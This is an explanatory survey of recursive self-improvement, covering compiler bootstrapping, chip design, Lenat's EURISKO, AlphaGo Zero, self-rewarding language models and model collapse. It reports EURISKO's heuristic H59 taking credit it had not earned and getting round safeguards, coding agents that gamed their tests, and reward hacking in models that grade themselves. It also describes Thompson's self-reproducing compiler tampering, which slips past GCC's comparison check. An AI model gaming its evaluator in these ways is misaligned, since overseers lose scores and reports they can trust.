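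Programmers use this result to find bugs. GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes the three-stage build that GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally goes through. The computer's existing compiler builds GCC, that copy builds a second, and the second builds a third. The build then automatically compares the files from the last two stages. They should match because a compiler's output should not depend on how the compiler itself was compiled, so a difference suggests that something is wrong. A reply in the help-list thread *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories* calls a third build without the comparison "completely redundant".

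GCC also offers a "profiled" build, which can make the compiler slightly faster. One stage records which parts of the compiler run most often, and the next uses that record to arrange the machine code better. The added speed comes from new information about how the program behaves, while the methods in the source stay the same.

The gain ends because the ideas are in the source code, which compiling doesn't change. Somebody has to edit the source to get another gain. In *Remembering Michael Levin (1940-2025)*, for example, the historian McJones recounts Levin's account of contributing a routine that turns certain functions that call themselves into loops. A compiler with a new routine like that can gain from compiling itself again.

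Writing the compiler in Lisp helped people make such changes. Robert Brayton had written an earlier Lisp compiler in assembly language, a notation close to machine code, and McJones reports that it was apparently harder to maintain. A good compiler thus makes it practical to write the next compiler in a more convenient language. This is a form of recursive improvement, but only if we count the programmers as part of the system.

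### Chiang's analogy

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against the intelligence explosion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay that used bootstrapping as an analogy. The example suits his purpose because a compiler succeeds in producing a better version of itself, with no human help during the build, but the improvement stops there.

A published reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, calls the analogy "quite a good" one but disputes the conclusion Chiang draws from it. It argues, among other things, that a bootstrap can pass on changes that aren't in the source. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that someone could tamper with a compiler's machine code so that it repeated the tampering whenever it compiled its own clean source. GCC's comparison would miss the change because the last two copies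 would still match. However, a person still has to make the original change, and copying it doesn't make the compiler any better.

Chiang had asked whether a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. The reply also objects that a step from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that it would then be "just a matter of iterating 50 times". This assumes that the steps don't shrink. If the first step adds one point and the feedback ratio is 0.9, fifty steps add just under 10 points and no number of steps adds more than 10. Small steps make it easier to believe that the process starts, but with the compiler the first step came without difficulty and there was no second.

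A better answer to Chiang is that an AI researcher might write a better version of itself, which a compiler cannot do. A compiler only applies *f* and does not look for a better one. Good's machine would do the work that Hart and Levin did. If an AI system can do that work, each cycle begins with new source code, and the argument that the third build must equal the second no longer applies.

The answer shows only that the analogy fails to rule out an intelligence explosion. We can't learn from compilers whether AI researchers would keep finding better methods, or whether each method would help them find the next. Chiang had considered a program as capable as an average human programmer. In a passage that the reply quotes, he compares running it for a year at a hundred times human speed to locking a person in a room for a century with one programming task. A single average programmer might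 run out of ideas in that room, but a laboratory could run thousands of copies of the program and let them perform experiments and share their results. That would be closer to the community of machine scientists that Hall had in mind.

The compiler example shows that running the same ideas faster can stop producing gains after one cycle. In any later case, we should therefore identify what corresponds to the source code and check whether the system itself changes it.

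According to *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay that mostly agrees with Chiang, he thought recursive improvement does happen, but in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. The computer industry is a good test of that view, because people have used computers to design faster computers for decades.

### Using computers to design computers

Engineers have long been unable to draw every part of a chip by hand. Instead, they describe what a circuit should do, and logic-synthesis software turns the description into a network of logic gates, the simple switches that make up a processor. Other software simulates the circuit so that engineers can find mistakes before a factory makes it. The design software then runs faster on the new chips, and engineers can use it for larger designs.

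Brayton worked on both loops. After his Lisp compiler, he led a team at IBM on a "silicon compiler", which does for circuits what an ordinary compiler does for programs. He also helped to develop logic synthesis and a method that, according to an obituary McJones quotes, remains fundamental to circuit simulation. The two loops differ in that every generation of chips came with new ideas, from processor layouts to ways of making smaller transistors. People supplied nearly all of those ideas, although AI has recently designed small parts of Google's chips.

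Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the economics of Moore's law, counts about 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, a total improvement of about 32 million times. Much of this came from physics, materials and factory equipment rather than the design loop. But nobody could place billions of transistors by hand, so the industry could not have got this far without computers.

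Unlike the doublings in Solomonoff's example, these did not come faster and faster, because the researchers were people. Faster chips sped up their simulations but not their thinking, and they still had to decide what to simulate, interpret the results and get the factory to work.

### Eighteen times the effort

Even that steady pace required more and more people. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), and means that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms.

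Their figure can be used to estimate what the loop would have achieved with a fixed research staff. If the effort needed rose by the same percentage with each doubling and reached 18 times its original level by the twenty-fifth, each doubling took about 13% more work than the one before. With its original staff size for the whole period, the industry would have managed about 12 doublings instead of 25. Chips would have become roughly 4,000 times as dense instead of 32 million times, and the twelfth doubling would have taken nearly four times as long as the first.

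Under the same assumptions, if each cycle lasts as long as the first doubling took, a fixed staff would gain 1 doubling in the first cycle, then 0.89, 0.81 and 0.73 in the next three, so the feedback ratio *k* starts at about 0.9. In later cycles *k* would creep towards 1, and the total gain would have no mathematical limit, like the sum of the series 10/*n*, although physics would eventually stop it. These numbers are rough because we count researchers as the only outside input, when firms also spent far more on factories, and we ignore the possibility that larger teams duplicate more work.

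The measured fall in productivity already includes any help from computers. Researchers in the 2010s had much better design software than those in the 1970s, yet each doubling took 18 times as many of them. Without the software, the increase would presumably have been larger, so the feedback was real but too weak to offset the growing difficulty of the work. The size of the computers' contribution is unknown because there is no comparable record of the industry working without them.

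Equitable Growth objects to treating the rising effort as a surprise. The latest doubling took chips from 32 million times the 1970 density to 64 million times, and there is no obvious reason this should be as easy as going from one to two. In absolute terms, the last doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first for perhaps 18 or 25 times the effort, which looks like spectacular progress per researcher. This is a fair criticism of treating exponential growth as the normal case. But feedback is better judged by how much sooner the next improvement arrives, and a design team with a million times the computing power does not finish its next chip a million times sooner.

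### Drexler's distributed loop

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written on nanotechnology and AI, thinks AI research now works in much the same way. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he describes many specialised tools that each remove some routine work from research while people still direct the process, and he rejects the picture of one machine rewriting itself. Some of the tools are AI systems, and the research they speed up then improves them. On his account, AI "already does" recursively improve.

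One of Drexler's examples is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a computer needs formulas for how the network's error changes when each weight changes. Researchers derived these by hand for each family of models until software such as Theano did it for them, which made new designs much easier to try. Another example is the search for good training settings, where Drexler says newer methods often cut the computation at least tenfold compared with trying every combination on a grid. As with the Lisp interpreter, that saving depends partly on how inefficient the old method was.

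He also says that removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would be revolutionary. If software did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go at most ten times faster. That would explain how thousands of useful tools could leave overall progress looking smooth.

Drexler gives a plausible mechanism and real examples, but he doesn't measure whether the speedup grows or shrinks with each round of tools. His claim is compatible with El Louadi's, because a process that people direct isn't autonomous. Such measurements do exist for the chip industry, which worked this way for decades.

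### The five questions

| | Compiler bootstrapping | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system improve? | The speed of its own machine code | The chips that run the next design software |
| Does the ability to improve rise? | It compiles faster but finds no new methods | Design software gets more powerful, but each doubling needs more researchers |
| Who or what is the evaluator? | A file comparison, a test suite and a clock | Simulations, factory tests and customers |
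| Which outside inputs grow? | None during the build | Research staff per doubling, more than 18-fold, and spending on factories |
| How many cycles ran, and did the gains shrink? | One useful cycle, then no gain | About 25 doublings; with a fixed staff, each cycle's gain would have shrunk by about a tenth at first |

Self-compiling compilers and the computers used to design chips could not improve their scores by changing their evaluator, since a test can show whether a chip works at the promised speed. Their gains are therefore unusually trustworthy, but both are limited mainly by the supply of new ideas.

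By El Louadi's three conditions, the compiler is autonomous once the build begins, but its progress isn't sustained. The chip industry sustained its progress for decades and had no final design to aim for, but it was never autonomous. Whether the industry counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether we include the engineers in the system. If we do, it easily meets Ord's inclusive definition, and El Louadi's table is wrong to list recursive self-improvement as unobserved without qualification. If we don't, the computers were tools in a process run by the engineers, and no machine could have continued it without them.

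## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

A compiler's gains stop because compiling never changes the ideas in its source code. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO, a program that could change its own search methods. It followed heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which created, tested and deleted others. EURISKO has a good claim to be the first program to improve itself recursively, although Lenat did much of the improving himself.

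### How AM ran out of discoveries

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program Lenat described in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976). AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to try a more general version of a concept that had few examples.

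AM arrived at numbers, addition and multiplication by combining and altering its concepts. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, explains that a heuristic for studying the inverse of an interesting operation then led it from multiplication to divisors, and a heuristic for finding extreme cases led it to the primes, the numbers with only two divisors. AM also proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

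After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it wasted time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics suited sets, while AM had moved on to numbers. It could invent new concepts but not the heuristics for exploring them. When Lenat tested this by adding some new heuristics himself, the share of good concepts rose only slightly, so something else may have been wrong too.

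### One heuristic through one change

Lenat's solution, described in his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, was to store heuristics in the same format as any other concept. Each heuristic was a record with labelled slots for its conditions, its actions, and a score for its worth from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic that could modify the concept of a spaceship or a prime number could therefore also modify other heuristics.

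Lenat describes one such change to a heuristic called H12. EURISKO had used H12 successfully many times, which triggered a second heuristic for generalising anything with a good record. H12's test for whether it might be relevant joined its conditions with AND, and a third heuristic changed the AND to OR. The new version needed only one condition to hold, so EURISKO considered it much more often. But it was actually relevant no more often than before, and its test ran no faster.

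EURISKO deleted the failed version and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another banned generalising that test, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Since most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the test.

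EURISKO discarded the bad version of H12, as an ordinary learning program would have, but it also changed how it would edit heuristics in future. That is recursive self-improvement on a small scale. The lesson was modest, though, because it ruled out one kind of bad edit without suggesting any good ones.

EURISKO had less success with the rest of its code. Lenat wrote the control program in a form that EURISKO could edit, but its edits always caused bugs. It did a little better with small functions. LISP has one equality test that compares the contents of two structures, and a faster one that checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that the fast test is a special case of the slow one and began substituting it in its own code. Most of these substitutions caused bugs, but a few were improvements.

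### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 parameters, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to what most players would bring. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It turned the differences into candidate design rules, tested them against records of earlier battles, and used those that passed to guide the next alterations. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles.

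The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the opponent's 20. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Lenat describes the winning ideas as loopholes in the rules and doubts that they apply to real navies. One loophole was that a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

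The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its specific design rules no longer worked, but a more general rule, to choose nearly extreme values, still did. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, and that in 1981 EURISKO could not have found a winning fleet in that time. This is good evidence that something in the process had become better at improving fleets. But Lenat had also gained a year's experience, and he already had a working model of the game. Running the 1982 problem without the 1981 heuristics would have separated these causes, but he doesn't report such a test. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew it.

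Lenat also applied EURISKO to three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers. This took about ten times as much computing time as the fleets, and roughly one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. One was a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, which Lenat's group adopted as the building block for its stacked designs. Another was a memory cell that, as Johnson reports, would work best on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist. People steered this search too. EURISKO started from the physics of semiconductors and quickly rediscovered well-known devices such as the silicon diode. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor advising the project, decided that semiconductor physics was too low a level to work at, and the team switched to designing paths for the current.

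The results were more disappointing in mathematics, where AM had stalled. In about 500 hours, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind Lenat thought AM had lacked. He suggested that mathematicians had left little to find in such elementary areas, or that his way of representing the mathematics was too rigid.

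### The rule that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat could not see why at first. After watching it closely, he found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers and shared the credit without having contributed anything.

Lenat had trouble preventing this because the heuristics could edit any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He finally made a small part of the code that they could not edit. This protected part gave EURISKO a fixed evaluator, so a heuristic could no longer raise its score by changing how the program assigned credit. The same problem has recurred in later coding agents that gamed their tests.

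EURISKO's self-improvement was therefore bounded in Chen and colleagues' sense, because it could rewrite its methods of search but not the standard for judging them. A simulator imposes a similar limit. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a program that runs experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics. It might rediscover Newton's laws, but no number of experiments would lead it to relativity, because relativity isn't in the simulation. Likewise, EURISKO could learn only about Traveller from further battles.

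### Why small changes stopped working

Lenat came to think that mathematics had been a lucky choice of subject for AM. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace AM's success to the way it represented concepts. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets", for instance, checked that an object was a set whose members were all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", the program tested for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. LISP has roots in mathematics, so small changes to a short LISP program often produced useful mathematics.

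AM's success ended as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, because a small change is more likely to break a long program than a short one. Heuristics were even less suited to such changes, since many had conditions or actions longer than a page of code. When Lenat first let heuristics modify one another in this form, the results were almost always useless.

Over six years, Lenat broke the long passages of code into dozens of narrower slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics again. But the representation had to keep growing, by about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics EURISKO found. EURISKO sometimes added slots itself, for example by dividing an overloaded list of a chip's parts into gates, wires and other types. Lenat says it did so only rarely, although he considered it one of the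 most important things the program could do.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) called the diagnosis correct but incomplete. Haase, a researcher at MIT, had spent some hours using EURISKO and had built his own prototype, which reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. He thought that a discovery program must also produce concepts it can use to make further discoveries. A program that combines AM's original 115 concepts into ordered pairs can make 13,225 of them, and once it has tried them all it has nothing left to do. If every pair becomes a new concept, the next round offers more than 170 million pairs. The program can then continue, though it needs good heuristics to choose among them.

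Haase's second paper titled *Discovery Systems* (1987) shows how one of AM's most productive rules, CANONIZE, broke this cycle. AM had one test for whether two lists were identical and another for whether they were the same size. CANONIZE searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size became identical, and found that replacing every item with the symbol T worked. A list of three books and a list of three ships would both become T, T, T. The rewritten list represents the number three, which is what the two lists have in common, and this discovery took AM from set theory to arithmetic.

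But CANONIZE could recognise only a few kinds of change to a list, such as reordering or removing items, and a row of identical Ts had no structure left to work on. The rule behind AM's most important advance never worked again. Even the step from rows of Ts to numbers depended on Lenat, who recognised what the rows represented and named the concept.

CANONIZE was a rule in AM, and Haase doesn't identify one that did the same damage in EURISKO. Lenat had planned for heuristics about heuristics to keep EURISKO's growing stock of concepts usable. Haase argued in 1986 that this plan appeared to have failed, and that EURISKO relied instead on general-purpose heuristics designed to avoid the problem. He still thought a discovery program would eventually have to revise its own heuristics, because those that work at one stage may not work at the next.

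Lenat's main paper on EURISKO gives no hit rate over time like the one for AM, so we can't calculate a feedback ratio or say how quickly the program's gains shrank.

### How much of the improvement was Lenat's

The H12 episode meets Ord's inclusive definition of recursive self-improvement. Lenat also reports an experiment in which EURISKO simulated the evolution of animals. When mutations were random, the animals hardly improved. EURISKO then learned rules for choosing mutations, such as changing two traits together if they had changed together in earlier successes, and the animals improved quickly. This resembles the comparison between earlier and later procedures that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found in few recent studies, though Lenat gives no figures and doesn't say whether both versions had the same computing budget. This record is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's 2015 statement that recursive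 self-improvement was purely theoretical, unless the term requires gains that don't taper off.

The case against EURISKO rests on how much Lenat did. After about every 12 hours of machine time on the fleets, he reviewed the results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have done about a hundred reviews over the 1,300 hours of computing he reports. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, while he spotted the value of some it had overlooked and removed errors it would have taken far too long to correct.

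These reviews made Lenat part of the evaluator as well as a source of outside input. His 60/40 split is an estimate that covers only the tournament. It does not show how EURISKO would have developed without his years of work on its representation, which he considered even more necessary than discovering new heuristics. EURISKO did improve its ability to improve itself, but there is no evidence that it could have kept doing so for long without him.

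### The recovered source code

For decades, outsiders had to rely largely on Lenat's reports. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase, by contrast, praised Lenat for returning to AM's failures at all, something he considered unusual in AI research.

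Lenat moved on to Cyc, which he first intended as a knowledge assistant for EURISKO, according to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. He kept EURISKO's code private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, White_Flame searched for file names printed in the AM thesis and found both programs in SAILDART, an online archive of old Stanford files. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password until his death that year.

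The code shows that EURISKO was a real, working program. Another programmer, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the LISP system Lenat used. White_Flame reports that this version needed almost no changes. Neither reports reproducing the tournament fleets or the circuits.

A successful run also can't show what Lenat contributed through his morning reviews. But if the archive's Traveller files are complete, researchers could now run EURISKO without those reviews and compare its fleets with the one that won in 1981. They could also prevent it from keeping new heuristics about heuristics and measure how much longer it takes to find a good fleet.

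## Self-play and models trained on their own output

EURISKO ran for about 12 hours at a time, and then Lenat reviewed its rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, trained for 40 days without such help. It started from random moves and learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its record is a good test of El Louadi's claim that self-improvement experiments stall after one or two cycles.

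### A network that learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each board position, the network estimates the probability of each possible move and who will win. The search improves on these quick, rough estimates by looking ahead. It follows a line of play to a new position, uses the network to evaluate that position, and updates its estimates of the moves that led there. It does this 1,600 times per move, in about 0.4 seconds, concentrating on moves that the network rates as probable or that have led to good positions so far. The move it explores most is usually much stronger than the network's first choice.

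The training loop has three steps.

1. The best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself, searching before every move.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
3. The new network plays 400 test games against the current best player. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next batch of games.

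Suppose the search recommends moves with probabilities π, and the game ends with result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network had given move probabilities *p* and a forecast *v*, training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term punishes bad forecasts, and the second punishes the network for giving low probability to moves the search liked. The better network then guides the next search, which finds still better moves for the network to copy.

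Even at the end of training, the network played much better with the search than without it. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with the search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games.

### Forty days of improvement

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

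At 25,000 games per batch, the two runs went through about 196 and 1,160 batches. Not every batch would have produced a new best player, but *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as getting slightly stronger with each iteration. Silver and colleagues also report that the rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that people expected from earlier research.

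The gains did shrink. The first run went from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level in 36 hours. That was a gain of well over 1,800 points, because AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 and Crazy Stone, an older program far better than random play, was rated about 1,900. The second run finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. If it reached AlphaGo Lee's level as quickly as the first run did, it gained the rest at less than 40 points a day. The comparison is rough because the runs used different networks and the programs had more thinking time in the final ratings, but it clearly suggests a feedback ratio below 1.

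### What AlphaGo Zero does to the plateau claim

AlphaGo Zero shows that self-improving programs don't generally level off after a cycle or two. But El Louadi limits his claim to experiments "explicitly designed to test the hypothesis" of an intelligence explosion, and DeepMind designed AlphaGo Zero to play Go. AlphaGo Zero therefore doesn't contradict his claim, though the claim covers few experiments.

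By his three conditions, AlphaGo Zero's improvement was sustained and autonomous but not open-ended. The program kept improving over hundreds of batches, even though people had defined what it searched and how to score it. This counts against his explanation that programs plateau because people define both. A fixed goal limits what a program can eventually learn, but the limit may be far above anything people have achieved.

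Whether this improvement was recursive is harder to say. A stronger player generates better games to learn from, so each improvement helps produce the next. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. One likely reason is that a fixed collection of human games can't improve as the network does.

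Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero did not improve the way it learned; people did that. When DeepMind compared network designs trained on the same games, replacing the type of layers used in AlphaGo Lee added over 600 Elo points, and merging its two networks into one added around 600 more. Together, these gains nearly equal the gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

In one small exception, DeepMind tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. Earlier products of the method therefore helped to adjust it, though people arranged the tuning both times.

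The rules of Go are the evaluator. They determine who wins every game, however strong the players become, and the program cannot change them. To train the program on a different game, DeepMind would have had to replace the rules, the board layout and its symmetries.

### A language model that grades itself

No rule determines which of two letters is better written, so developers usually train language models on human preferences. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the model do the judging instead. They trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers to produce the first model, M1.

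Each later round had four steps.

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer out of five, three times over, and took the average.
4. Training made the model more likely to give the answer it had graded highest and less likely to give the one it had graded lowest.

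M1's grades produced 3,964 pairs of answers for training M2, and M2's grades produced 6,942 pairs for training M3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench conversation test, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| The mathematics, code and reasoning part of MT-Bench | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
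| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The grading row is the most interesting because the model received no new examples of grading after M1. If training it to answer better also made it a better grader, then M2 produced better training data for M3 than M1 had produced for M2, which would be recursive self-improvement.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The evaluation set for grading had only 541 examples, so changes of one or two points could be noise, and M3 beat M2 on only three of the five measures of grading. M3 also had 75% more training pairs than M2. A fair test would be to train two copies of M2 on the same number of pairs, one on pairs graded by M1 and the other on pairs graded by M2.

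The second gain in win rate was 93% as large as the first, or about 69% as large in log-odds, which suit percentages better. Some of both gains may come from how GPT-4 grades answers, since longer answers tend to get higher grades and M3's were on average 2.3 times as long as M1's. The later models also did better in a blind human comparison of answers to 50 prompts, though the judges were Yuan and colleagues themselves.

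### When more rounds stop helping

Yuan and colleagues stopped after M3 and expected the improvement to level off eventually. The model was already getting worse at school mathematics by then. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics, and has the model grade individual steps of a solution instead.

A simplified version of the loop shows why it might level off. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Write π*ₜ*(*y*) for the probability of answer *y* in round *t*, and β for a setting that controls how far one round can move the model. In the standard form of this training, the ideal result of a round is

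π*ₜ*₊₁(*y*) ∝ π*ₜ*(*y*)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. After one round it gives the right answer 69% of the time, then 84%, then 96%. Further rounds can add at most 4 percentage points. If the model started at 40%, the same three rounds would lower this to 31%, 16% and 4%.

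In either case, the model becomes more likely to give the answer it already favored, without learning anything new about the question. Its average score rises if those answers are mostly right, but the gains run out after a few rounds.

A judge that stays the same while the model changes causes a different problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the feedback stops becoming more useful, and the model starts reward hacking, or getting high grades without giving better answers. EURISKO's H59 did something similar when it assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Meta-Rewarding tries to prevent this by having the model grade its own grading and training it on those grades as well. This may keep the judge improving for longer, but those grades can also be wrong.

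In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues found the same division across the field. Self-training works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but degrades where nothing can check them.

### Training without human-written problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies self-play to code. In each task, a short program, its input or its output is hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

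The model both writes and solves the tasks. For the first two types of task, it proposes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The computer rejects programs that fail to run, do something unsafe, or give different results each time. For the third type, the model takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a description for it. The model then tries to solve the tasks, and the computer checks its solutions by running code. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and for setting tasks that it can solve only some of the time.

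The last reward serves the same purpose as an equal opponent in Go. As the model improves, old tasks become too easy to earn a reward, so it has to write harder ones. The supply of tasks has no fixed limit. But the training method and the evaluator, which is the software that runs the code, don't change.

"Zero data" is also a slight exaggeration, because it applies only to the additional training. The method starts with a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random weights.

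### Model collapse

Models that train on their own output with nothing to check it can get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. In an experiment published in 2024, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate replacements for all the articles, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much milder when they kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

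When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose each model learns only from 1,000 samples of the previous model's output, and a fact appears on average once in 1,000 samples. There is a 37% chance that the first set doesn't contain the fact, in which case no later model can learn it.

Overall variety declines more slowly. Let *D* be the chance that two random samples differ, and *N* the number of samples per generation. If each new model reproduces its training samples exactly, then on average

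*D*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/*N*) × *D*ₜ

because there is a 1 in *N* chance of drawing the same training sample twice. With 1,000 samples, about 90% of the variety remains after 100 generations and 37% after 1,000. Real models lose it faster because they also make mistakes in copying, and because the usual ways of generating text favour likely words over unlikely ones.

### Zenil's argument

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, thinks this rules out an intelligence explosion driven by today's language models. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) treats self-training as a mixture in which a share α of each generation's data comes fresh from the real world and the rest from the previous model. He argues that an autonomous system must eventually rely almost entirely on its own output, so α must approach zero. The system then loses variety, as in the example above, and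 its picture of the world starts to drift.

The drift follows from a short equation. Let *eₜ* be the model's error about some average quantity in generation *t*, and ξ*ₜ* the new random error that each round of training adds. Then

*eₜ*₊₁ = (1 − α) × *eₜ* + ξ*ₜ*

Fresh data pulls the error back towards zero. With α at 10%, the typical error settles at about 2.3 times the error from a single round, and with α at 1%, it settles at about 7 times. With α at zero, the error keeps growing and reaches 10 times the single-round error after 100 rounds. This fits the experiment in which keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage.

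One of the strong assumptions behind the mathematics is that the random error is the same size in every round. If each generation instead learned from twice as many samples as the last, the errors would shrink fast enough to keep the total within about 1.4 times the first round's error, even with no fresh data. The earlier example would lose only about 0.2% of its variety. Doubling the samples forever is impractical, but a few dozen generations would require only a finite number.

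Zenil also treats autonomy as doing without fresh data. A system that runs its own experiments gets a constant supply of facts about the world, yet it is still autonomous in the sense that matters to El Louadi. Zenil himself says that general AI would need continuous contact with reality. His argument therefore supports a need for outside information, which could come from sources other than people.

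Zenil's other main argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. He concludes that a closed loop can't become more intelligent. But a system can perform better without new information by working out more of what its existing information implies. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet nobody can play well from the rules alone. AlphaGo Zero improved by calculating their consequences. Zenil makes a similar distinction between predicting a program's output and running the program, and he recommends combining language models with systems that run programs.

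### Whether a checker is enough

The model of collapse also assumes that each generation trains on everything the last one produced. Methods that work discard most of that output. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time and a program removes every wrong solution. The model then trains only on its own correct solutions. The checker has supplied the outside signal without any new human-written data.

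Zenil accepts this for games and other settings where formal rules or running code can show whether an answer is correct. He says AlphaZero-style learning requires a perfect checker, that open-ended subjects such as reasoning about the physical world don't have one, and that models learn to exploit imperfect ones.

These loops can work with imperfect feedback. In AlphaGo Zero, the result of a game is an unreliable measure of any single move, because the winner may have played some bad moves and the loser some good ones. Such errors average out over millions of games, but errors that always favour the same wrong answers do not.

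Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, 20 right and 80 wrong, and the checker reliably accepts 8 of the wrong ones along with all 20 right ones. A model trained on the 28 accepted attempts improves from 20% to about 71% correct. In the next round, all its remaining mistakes are of the kind the checker accepts, so checking removes nothing and the model stays at 71%. This is the large gain followed by a plateau that El Louadi describes, but the plateau is caused by the checker, and a better checker would start the improvement again.

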